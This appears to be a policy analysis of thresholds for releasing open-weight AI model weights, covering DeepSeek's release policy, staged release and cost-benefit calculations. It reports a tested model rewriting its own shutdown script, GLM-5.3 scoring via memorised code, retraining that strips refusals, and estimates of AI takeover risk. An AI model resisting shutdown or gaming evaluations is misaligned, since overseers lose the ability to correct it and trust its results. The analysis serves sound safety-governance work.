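A relative threshold compares a model with other models, while an absolute one sets a fixed level of capability or risk. A relative threshold has no ceiling because each release can raise the baseline for the next. This is true even if the rule allows no increase over the baseline, because once a developer outside the rule publishes a much more dangerous model, every developer under the rule may match it.

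Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard evaluation for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This approach has a similar weakness to the EU's relative test, because an open model of fixed ability would move into a lighter category as closed models improved. Tse and colleagues guard against this by also adopting red lines, which suspend a release regardless of where the frontier is. They also recommend reviewing periodically whether small increases have added up.

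An absolute threshold can hold back a model for very little benefit. Suppose a rule written in June 2026 had barred the open-weight release of any model that could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Once Kimi K3's weights were public, the rule would still have barred the release of a second model of the same ability. This would have done little to hinder attackers, but it would have denied hospitals and small companies a second supplier and perhaps a better tool for defending themselves.

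A rule can use both kinds of threshold. The rule in the next table keeps the previous section's limit of 30 per cent on the simulated network attacks and adds an upper limit of 60 per cent. All scores are for models that testers have retrained as a professional team would.

| Altered model's score | Shown to be no more dangerous than an open model already in wide use | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Publish | Publish in stages |
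| 30% to 60% | Publish after independent review | Host only |
| Above 60% | Host only | Host only |

The developer has to prove how its model compares with what is already available, including on cost and ease of use. Heron scored 34 per cent and the best open model scored 31. If testers had made 200 independent attempts with each, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +12 points. Heron might be no better or it might be much better, so its developer hosts it without releasing the weights until a larger test shows which.

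The two thresholds conflict in the middle row. A developer may publish a model above the absolute limit if its equal is already public, so one company's careless release can still allow others to follow. This applies only up to 60 per cent. Above that, the rule will sometimes withhold a model whose equal anyone can download. This is hard to justify if the second model adds nothing. It makes more sense when the possible harm is very large, because the second model may be cheaper to run or succeed where the existing one fails, and testers could easily miss a small difference.

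An absolute limit can change over time. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that releasing models with strong biological abilities would cause many expected deaths under present defences, but that much better screening of DNA orders would reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues likewise make their thresholds depend on how well society can withstand and recover from harm. A rule-setter could therefore raise the limit after DNA suppliers improve their screening, or after hospitals repair the weaknesses that a model exploits, but a more dangerous competing model would not be a reason to raise it.

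## How published rules and positions set the threshold

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 combines relative and absolute thresholds. The company compares each new model with the best ones already available, then checks the stronger candidates against red lines, which mark outcomes it considers unacceptable. Concordia AI and Z.AI had published their framework for open-weight developers in November. Both documents start from what a model can do, whereas lawmakers mostly count training compute.

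The table compares them with three other published positions. Each omits at least one part of the threshold or states it too vaguely to apply.

| Rule or position | Quantity | Value | Consequence | Who decides | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Capability in each of four risk areas | The best open model, the best closed models, and red lines | Release, conditional release or no download | DeepSeek, through an internal committee | A summary and reasons in the model card |
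| Tse and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of harm | Red and yellow lines, with few numbers | Full, staged or suspended release | The developer | Whatever the developer publishes |
| CFG | Risk and demonstrated safety | Credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated | A tier of release | Developers, evaluators and governments share the work | Little, without a common standard |
| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | Capability after harmful retraining | The "High" level, with undisclosed cut-offs | One input to the release decision | OpenAI | The test scores |
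| Amodei's proposal | Dangerous capabilities | "Sufficiently capable", undefined | Mandatory testing before release | Presumably governments | Nothing yet |

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. The company assigns a level in each area separately instead of using an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre in general but excellent at hacking therefore faces the stricter conditions. The next table is based on 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

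| Level | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

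Exame points out that approval to host a model doesn't cover publishing its weights. DeepSeek can therefore offer a strong model through its website and API without releasing them.

Before publishing any model, the company tests it without the filters used in its hosted service. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, and a recent evaluation suggests that this matters. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40 per cent without the filters and 12 per cent with them.

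Testing a model with its service filters off is still much milder than a worst-case test, because the model keeps its training to refuse. Press accounts describe the removal of external filters but no retraining. The next table illustrates how much this could matter, reusing the scores on simulated network attacks from Heron, the hypothetical model in earlier sections. It assumes that the best open model, as uploaded, completes 8 per cent of these attacks.

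| How DeepSeek's testers would compare the models | Heron | Best open model | Best closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models as uploaded, closed model through an ordinary account | 6% | 8% | 9% | L1 |
| Open models retrained, closed model with its safeguards off | 34% | 31% | 68% | L2 |
| Open models retrained, closed model through an ordinary account | 34% | 31% | 9% | L3 |

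The same weights can be assigned to any of the three levels. The case in the bottom row could really happen, because DeepSeek can buy access to a competitor's closed model but can't switch off its safeguards. The mistake in that row would make the rule stricter. The mistake in the top row is worse, because it would let Heron through with a routine assessment.

The choice of benchmark matters just as much, because a knowledge exam and a hacking test could place the same model at different levels. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on science questions but fell far behind it on building exploits.

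### A margin that only DeepSeek can see

The L1 and L2 boundaries move whenever a competitor releases a better model, which is a weakness of any relative threshold. The red lines are meant to stay fixed. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek based its red-line analysis on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with five kinds of red line across the four risk areas. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek acknowledges that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is only beginning.

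A model at L3 may be published only if the analysis finds a safety margin between its remaining risk and the red line. DeepSeek has not said how big the margin must be. Suppose the red line corresponds to 60 per cent on a set of network attacks and a retrained model scores 50. That ten-point margin may be plenty if the testers were skilled and progress in agent software is slow, or too small if a better agent adds fifteen points next spring. 程 also lists how to quantify the margin among the problems the industry hasn't solved.

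DeepSeek has promised to use its model cards to confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including external ones, and give the reasons for release. However, ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't commit to publishing its full margin analyses, so outsiders may learn that a margin exists without learning its size. Even this would be more than most Chinese developers have disclosed. Actualno reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published safety test results for about 31 (3.6 per cent) of 857 models from China's nine leading AI companies.

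At DeepSeek, an AI ethics committee of at least seven people must approve open-weight releases at L2 and above, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Its members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts attend only when invited, so the decision stays inside the company. DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, which helps, but people with a commercial interest in the launch still sit on the committee. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

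Outside review is also rather concentrated. Concordia AI co-wrote the red lines that DeepSeek uses, and DeepSeek commissioned it to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Concordia may have done both jobs well, but an evaluator that had not helped write the red lines would be more likely to notice flaws in them.

If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent say they will take the last approach with hacking, by weakening that ability in their advanced models. Whoever sets the threshold should test such models after retraining, because a developer may have suppressed the ability without removing it.

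DeepSeek also lists licences and terms of use among its safeguards, though its usual MIT License permits almost anything. Even stricter terms deserve little credit as safeguards. CFG cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in their licence.

It is unclear whether the policy still stands as written. On 4 December, the day after publication, 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so the outlet relied on copies others had saved.

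### Four dimensions and few numbers

Tse and colleagues take their red lines from the same source as DeepSeek and pair them with yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its precautions. Before either document appeared, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used red and yellow lines to assess models in seven risk areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). For each risk, its researchers considered where a model runs, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. Tse and colleagues add a fourth consideration, how well society can cope.

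| Dimension | What the developer has to judge | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs, and under what oversight | It can run anywhere, from a hospital to an unregulated personal project |
| Threat source | Who might cause harm, and with what resources | The developer can't exclude anyone |
| Enabling capability | What the model lets them do | Users can add to it by retraining |
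| Societal resilience | How well society withstands and recovers from harm | Defenders can use the weights too, but can't have them withdrawn |

A hypothetical red line shows how the dimensions fit together. A developer might refuse to release a model if a trained biologist, working unsupervised in a country where suppliers don't screen DNA orders, could use it to complete a dangerous project that she couldn't complete without it. The same capability might fall below the line if suppliers started screening, or if the developer hosted the model and monitored it for misuse.

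This also explains why Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open weights. A hosted service absorbs some of the risk, provided its safeguards work. Suppose they stop 80 per cent of harmful attempts, and a rule-setter accepts a hosted model that would succeed in 40 per cent of attempts if nobody intervened. Successful attacks then make up 0.40 × 0.20, or 8 per cent of attempts. With nobody to stop them, an open model would have to succeed in no more than 8 per cent of attempts to give the same result. If users can trick the hosted safeguards so often that they stop only half of all attempts, the equivalent figure for open weights rises to 20 per cent. Good safeguards on hosted models therefore widen the gap between the two thresholds. (The example assumes equal numbers of attempts, and open release probably attracts more.)

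Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement across the four dimensions instead of this calculation, and they give few numbers. This is partly reasonable, because nobody has the data to say how much a ten-point gain in a laboratory trial changes the risk of an epidemic. But one careful developer could put a model in the yellow zone and another could put the same model in the red zone, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken the rule.

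They also leave loss of control out of the risks they analyse, although the red lines they adopt cover it. They argue that no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse, and plan to revisit the decision if such evidence appears. Concordia's own test of DeepSeek's model may be a first piece of that evidence, since the model interfered with its shutdown script more than three times as often without the service's filters. DeepSeek's decision to make loss of control one of its four areas looks like the safer choice, even though one behaviour in a test is much less serious than losing control of an AI system.

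The framework also covers accidents. Someone who retrains a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals, and a flaw in a popular open model spreads to every product built on it. A test for deliberate misuse would miss most of these accidents, so a rule based only on attackers' success rates covers only part of what Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh.

### Release in tiers

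*Beyond the binary*, a July 2025 report by CFG, starts from a coordination problem. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent one after minimal evaluation. The report cites Meta as an example of weak self-regulation because it released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

CFG's tiered proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, who should open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks effectively. DeepSeek applies a similar burden at L3 but not at L1, where a model passes if it is weaker than something already public.

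The principle still doesn't specify what to measure or what value to set as the threshold. One evaluator might accept a 99 per cent refusal rate as evidence that a developer has mitigated the risk, while another would dismiss it because users can remove the refusals. CFG wants safety institutes and other experts to define the thresholds, and governments to regulate use and prepare society for what the thresholds allow through. Until someone defines the thresholds, companies will interpret "credible evidence" differently.

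Among the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. CFG treats size as an imperfect guide to capability, but a gap this wide is a good reason to exempt small models from the full procedure.

### American levels that rest on words

American developers mostly define their levels by describing a capability. OpenAI's "High" level in biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and the answer varies with the test. A company could cite Active Site's laboratory trial to place models from mid-2025 below the level, or the computer-based study by researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio to place them above it.

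xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published the weights of some older Grok models. In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts the behaviours it evaluates into abuse potential, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks; concerning propensities, such as a tendency to deceive users; and dual-use capabilities, such as hacking. These groups bear very differently on a release of weights. Resistance to jailbreaks protects a hosted service, but someone with the weights can retrain the model instead of tricking it. Propensities can change with retraining as well. For an open release, the rule-setter should give most weight to the dual-use capabilities, measured after retraining.

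*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and concluded that their vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18.

The EU's code of practice is more demanding on paper. It asks signatories to set clear and measurable risk thresholds and to explain how these guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). That comparison, from November 2025, lists framework documents for five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. None of the twelve safety policies METR (2025) listed in March came from a Chinese developer. By December 2026, DeepSeek and Z.AI had both put their names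 to rules that, unlike American developers' general frameworks, were written specifically for open weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports circulated that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

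Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. He argued that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be such businesses. Such a ban would set the threshold by the developer's nationality, which has no direct connection with what a model knows or can do.

He accepted much of the letter, including that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case.

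Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models when closed ones blocked their work, so open weights do help some defenders. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on failed weapons programmes is a reason to doubt the word "quickly". But the balance between attack and defence may well differ between hacking and biology, since a hospital can install a software patch much sooner than a country can develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and a general claim about open weights can't settle both cases.

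Amodei instead proposes mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", covering hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He points to recent industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also believes testing should decide whether open models pose an increased risk. A worst-case test can show what a retrained model does and whether its safeguards survive, but it can't show whether defenders will benefit more than attackers, because that also depends on how quickly vaccines arrive and hospitals repair their software. The societal resilience dimension is meant to cover those factors.

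The proposal also leaves most of the threshold unspecified. The rule needs a quick first screen, perhaps training compute plus a few benchmarks, to decide which models are "sufficiently capable" to test. It also needs a failing score and a consequence for failing. Testing open and closed models the same way shouldn't mean treating them the same way afterwards, because a company hosting a closed model can still monitor its customers.

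The critics' suspicion of Anthropic is understandable. The company sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones, and its other two requests, tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, would also slow some of its rivals. Amodei says he wants both to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority or deepening repression at home.

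Mandatory tests could favour closed developers even if nobody intends it. Active Site's laboratory trial cost about a third of DeepSeek's estimate for training V3. A company with large revenues can afford that more easily than one that gives its weights away, and a closed developer can earn money from a hosted model during a trial. Shared trials and an exemption for weaker models would reduce the burden. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason for somebody else to choose the tests and the pass mark, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

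The argument made by the letter's supporters also has a gap. If open weights are beneficial on balance, that is a reason not to ban the whole category, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a particular model that is far better at hacking than anything already public. Someone could support everything Amodei accepts in the letter and still withhold that model.

Mandatory testing would have to be global to work, as Amodei acknowledges, since a model published in one country is available in every other. He thinks the Chinese government might agree to limited cooperation on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because it also wants to avoid them.

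### What governments have done since

China has acted through its standards committee, National Technical Committee 260, which publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework (separate from Concordia's similarly named document). The second version, from 2025, contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which also noted that the government had generally supported open models. In the third version, published in September 2026, the committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models can get round their safeguards and resist being switched off. Actualno describes DeepSeek's policy as a direct result of this change in attitude.

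The Carnegie Endowment expects a strong evaluation system to be critical if China wants to improve frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation. DeepSeek's policy also depends on such a system. A standards committee's warning can push a company to test its models, but the company still needs tests whose results it can compare with a red line.

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, so it can overrule a developer's own committee. But a model could reach L3 in hacking under DeepSeek's policy and still fall below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. To keep the weights from spreading, the Commission would then have to designate the model individually before the developer uploads it.

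## Combine the measures into a release decision

A rule-setter who measures one model in several ways will often get results that point to different decisions, and needs a way to combine them. The example here is Egret, a hypothetical model that is somewhat more capable than Heron. Its developer trained it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, removed its refusals and tested it, with these results:

- Egret scored above expert virologists on a virology test.
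- Novices with Egret succeeded at laboratory exercises 1.4 times as often as novices with internet search. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 2.6.
- A software agent running Egret finished a whole attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 runs.

All the values for Egret, including the costs and probabilities below, are invented, though the uplift figures are close to the pooled estimate from Active Site's trial.

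### The outcome under each rule

| Rule | Threshold | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 10^25 FLOP | Release | Release |
| Knowledge only | The experts' average on the virology test | Withhold | No answer |
| Realised capability | Twofold uplift; 10 per cent of attacks finished | Release on the estimate, withhold on the upper bound | Withhold |

The compute rule uses a single number, so it gives the same answer for virology and hacking. The virology test doesn't measure hacking ability, and a security exam would be a poor measure of a model that can work out an attack by reading code.

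Egret's hacking result is fairly strong evidence despite the small number of runs. A model that finished 10 per cent of attacks on average would finish three or more out of ten only 7 per cent of the time. But AISI treats its cyber-range results as weaker evidence than results from its short tasks because it has few ranges, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI also says its tests may slightly understate what open models can do, since it didn't tune its set-up for them.

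Some hacking scores overstate ability instead. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined. Presumably the model could compare the altered code with the original it remembered. An attacker looking for an undiscovered flaw has no clean original for comparison, so this kind of score is a weaker basis for a threshold than a completed attack.

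It is better to use the measures in sequence than to average Egret's results, because low training compute doesn't make a completed attack any less serious. First, compute and a few questions about how the developer trained the model determine whether it needs testing. Egret would be exempt from testing under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not under one of 10^24. The knowledge exam then shows which expensive trials are worth running. If Egret had scored at chance on virology even after retraining, its developer could reasonably have skipped the novice trial. The final decision depends on realised capability, measured after testers have retrained the model as a capable attacker would.

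The stricter of the two fields decides the outcome, because anyone who downloads the weights for biology also gets the hacking ability. This doesn't apply if the developer can really remove one of the abilities before publishing.

### A margin for uncertain results

In biology, Egret's estimated uplift of 1.4 is below the twofold threshold, but the data are also consistent with an uplift of 2.6. If the safety margin requires the whole interval to lie below 2, the rule-setter would withhold the model. Even a more lenient 80 per cent interval would reach slightly above 2.

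The developer can narrow the interval by testing more people. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios like these, the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If Egret's trial had 150 participants and the estimate stayed at 1.4, increasing that to about 500 would bring the upper bound below 2. The estimate could also move in either direction in a larger trial.

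This margin covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. It doesn't cover the difference between a harmless exercise and a real weapon, or anything that happens to the model after the trial.

### Room for later improvements

A model's released weights don't change, but people retrain copies of them and write better software around them. GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how much retraining can matter. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every improvement came from further training.

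| Z.AI's own results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Exploit tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| Exploit tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

Suppose a rule had allowed the release of any model that scored below 40 per cent on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 would have passed by more than 15 points. Two months later, a model with the same base and further training would have exceeded the limit by 14 points. Giving GLM-5.2 six hours instead of two increased the number of tasks solved by about a third, while the further training more than tripled the number.

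An outside team would probably not have achieved this as quickly, because Z.AI had its own training environments and a lot of experience with the model. Axios reports that Z.AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the hacking ability was at least partly intended, although the model card describes it as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. The deliberate training makes it more likely that a team with similar aims could repeat some of the improvement.

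Suppose the rule-setter expects better tools, retraining and more experienced users to multiply Egret's uplift by 1.3 over the next two years. The estimate then rises to about 1.8 and the upper bound to 3.4. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold for today's test from 2 to about 1.54 (2 / 1.3). If the estimate stayed at 1.4, Egret would need a trial with more than 7,000 people to pass. A model with an estimated uplift of 1, meaning no effect, could pass with about 350. The allowance therefore makes Egret almost impossible to approve, but a model that doesn't help novices still has a realistic chance.

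Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model whenever they materially change its training data, later training, architecture, agent tools or mode of release. Under that rule, Z.AI couldn't have relied on its assessment of GLM-5.2 when it released GLM-5.3. But after an open release, other people make most of the changes and nobody can require them to retest, so the developer has to allow for those changes before releasing the model.

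### When the odds justify a release

A safety margin doesn't show how cautious a rule-setter should be. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *B* the benefit of releasing a safe model, and *C* the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Release is worth more than withholding if:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*).

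Suppose that releasing Egret brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a harm of 5,000 if it is dangerous. The developer should then release it only if the chance of danger is below 100 / 5,100, or 1.96 per cent. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of benefit to harm affects the decision. The 5,000 is an average that already includes the chance that attackers fail for lack of materials or skill, and it counts only harm that existing models wouldn't have made possible.

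Before any testing, the rule-setter thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Egret is dangerous in biology. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that fail it, and its specificity is the share of safe models that pass. If both are 60 per cent and Egret passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to:

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 3.4 per cent.

That is still too high, so the developer should withhold Egret even though it passed. If both are 90 per cent, a pass gives:

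(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6 per cent,

and the developer should release it. The next table gives the expected value of release in each case and repeats the calculation with a harm estimate ten times lower. Withholding has a value of zero, so a negative number means that the developer should withhold.

| Evidence | Chance of danger | Value of release if danger costs 5,000 | Value of release if danger costs 500 |
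|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | −155 | +70 |
| Passes the 60% test | 3.4% | −73 | +80 |
| Fails the 60% test | 7.3% | −273 | +56 |
| Passes the 90% test | 0.6% | +70 | +97 |
| Fails the 90% test | 32% | −1,539 | −93 |

At the lower cost, the acceptable chance of danger rises to 100 / 600, or 16.7 per cent. The developer could then release Egret without a test, and would withhold it only if it failed the 90 per cent test. The 60 per cent test is useless at either cost because neither result affects the decision. At a cost of 5,000, a test needs sensitivity and specificity of about 72.5 per cent each for a pass to justify release.

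Several weak tests can add up to a strong one. Passing two independent 60 per cent tests would lower the chance of danger to 2.3 per cent, and passing three would lower it to 1.5 per cent, which is enough. But two virology exams with similar questions are not independent, because if one misses a dangerous model, the other probably will too.

Nobody knows the sensitivity of real tests, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe. For uplift trials, statistical power gives a partial answer. Active Site's trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and, by design, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If doubled odds count as dangerous, a non-significant result would lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 5 per cent to 3.4 per cent, no better than the 60 per cent test.

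Egret's own trial result is even less informative. In proportional terms, an uplift of 1.4 is almost exactly midway between 1 and 2, because 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2. The result is therefore about as likely if Egret doubles novices' success as if it has no effect, so the chance of danger stays close to 5 per cent. On biology alone, the developer should withhold Egret if the loss from danger is 5,000 and release it if the loss is 500.

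The hacking calculation is different because Egret has already shown that it can complete an attack. With *p* close to 1, release makes sense only if the added harm is smaller than the benefit. That could be true if a public model already performs as well and costs no more to run, but the developer would have to show that it does.

### Withheld weights can be released later

So far, withholding has meant never releasing the model. The developer can also wait, run a better test and release the weights if Egret passes. Suppose the wait costs a quarter of the benefit, so that a safe release is worth 75 instead of 100, and the developer uses the time to run the 90 per cent test. If danger costs 5,000, the expected value of this plan is:

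0.95 × 0.9 × 75 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 5,000 ≈ +39.

This beats both releasing Egret immediately (−155) and never releasing it (0).

Immediate release is sometimes the better choice, though. If the harm from a dangerous model is set at 500, immediate release is worth 70 and waiting for the test is worth about 62. Waiting is then better only if the delay loses less than about 15 per cent of the benefit. A rule should also set a date for reviewing each withheld model, since a developer with a profitable hosted service has little reason to finish the tests.

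### Greenblatt's case for accepting the risk

A larger benefit also raises the acceptable chance of danger. If releasing a safe Egret were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the acceptable chance would be 16.7 per cent, the same as if the harm were ten times lower. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that the benefit of open weights may be large enough to change the decision. He wrote it soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

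Greenblatt estimates that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks such models would raise the chance of a pandemic like this by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so his total implies an increase of about 0.33 points or some deadlier outbreaks. He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

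He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because he is more worried about AI systems taking control from humans. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30 per cent, and expects perhaps 20 per cent of people to die from AI takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce the risk of takeover by letting outside researchers study and retrain strong models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

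A 20 per cent loss from a world population of about 8.2 billion is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would therefore break even if it reduced those deaths by about one part in 16,000. Needing such a small reduction makes the argument look strong but also makes it fragile, because an equally small increase in those deaths would double the harm from release. Greenblatt accepts that open weights may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably harmful. A reader adds that states such as North Korea could retrain a frontier model that they couldn't have built.

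There is little evidence about the size of the research benefit. One commenter found few signs that safety researchers had used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The researchers mostly used models with 8 to 32 billion weights, which developers could publish while withholding the largest ones. A reply pointed to research on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and Casper and colleagues credit R1's release with making independent safety research possible near the frontier. Greenblatt says open weights would be much less beneficial if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. A rule-setter should therefore count only the research that needs a public download, and that research probably doesn't justify raising Egret's benefit from 100 to 1,000.

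Greenblatt's conclusion is more cautious than his cost-benefit estimate suggests. He doesn't advocate releasing such models, and he would consider a release aggressive and unilateral unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. He advises people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against these releases. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

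He also wants developers of such models to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. If filtering reduced the harm assigned to Egret from 5,000 to 2,000, the acceptable chance of danger would rise from 1.96 to 4.8 per cent, still just below Egret's 5 per cent chance.

### Release in stages

A developer can collect better evidence while it gradually widens access. Z.AI did this briefly with GLM-5.3. It introduced the model to selected security partners on 14 August 2026, with the weights due two weeks later. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

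This was better than publishing everything on the first day, but Z.AI announced the length of the delay before it had the results. Its model card contains capability scores but no findings from the safety review, so outsiders can't tell what would have extended the delay.

The most useful independent assessments came later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The paper, an Anthropic study, also found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but Irregular's results are consistent with these findings. Pogorelec reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 had refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and had completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an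 open-weight model. If Z.AI had waited for this evidence, the delay would have been eleven weeks instead of two.

Z.AI can reply that defenders benefit from quick access too. The company says its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports. Axios adds that the company offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But for a release decision, the number of flaws fixed is more useful than the number found, since attackers with the weights may find the same flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic use a more lasting restriction, which requires organisations to register before using the companies' strongest hacking models. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview while access was limited, Fasano and colleagues report.

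Thinking Machines proposes a longer series of stages, each intended to produce evidence or strengthen defences. The company admits it hasn't decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, so the last column of the table gives invented conditions for Egret.

| Stage | Purpose | Condition for Egret's next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the hosted model | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model | Software owners have fixed 90 per cent of the serious flaws that Egret found |
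| Vetted defenders retrain the hosted model | Build tools that detect and block attacks | Working defences are in use, and no retrained version is more dangerous than a model already public |
| Vetted safety researchers examine the weights | Study how the model fails and how much it could do | Independent testers confirm the developer's worst-case results |
| The public uses a monitored service | See how people try to misuse the model | A larger trial puts the upper bound on uplift below 1.54, and monitoring reveals no serious new form of misuse |
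| Anyone downloads the weights | Offline use, permanent copies and full freedom to adapt | None |

Egret can enter the first stage because its hacking ability is useful to defenders and the developer can still close their accounts. It can't yet move to the last stage. The hacking result may stop being an obstacle if defenders fix the flaws Egret finds or an equally capable model becomes public, but the biology result needs a larger trial. Thinking Machines stresses that its stages don't automatically end in publication, so a model like Egret could stay a monitored service indefinitely.

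Letting customers retrain a model on the developer's servers keeps much of the value of openness, because they can use their own data and training methods. The developer can still monitor them and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. Because retraining can weaken safeguards or add abilities, the developer has to check the models customers make as well as the requests they send.

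People planning an attack have good reason to avoid a service that records their requests, so a year of monitored public use with little sign of misuse doesn't show that they would ignore a model they could download. Misuse that appears despite monitoring is more informative, since it will probably increase once the monitoring is gone.

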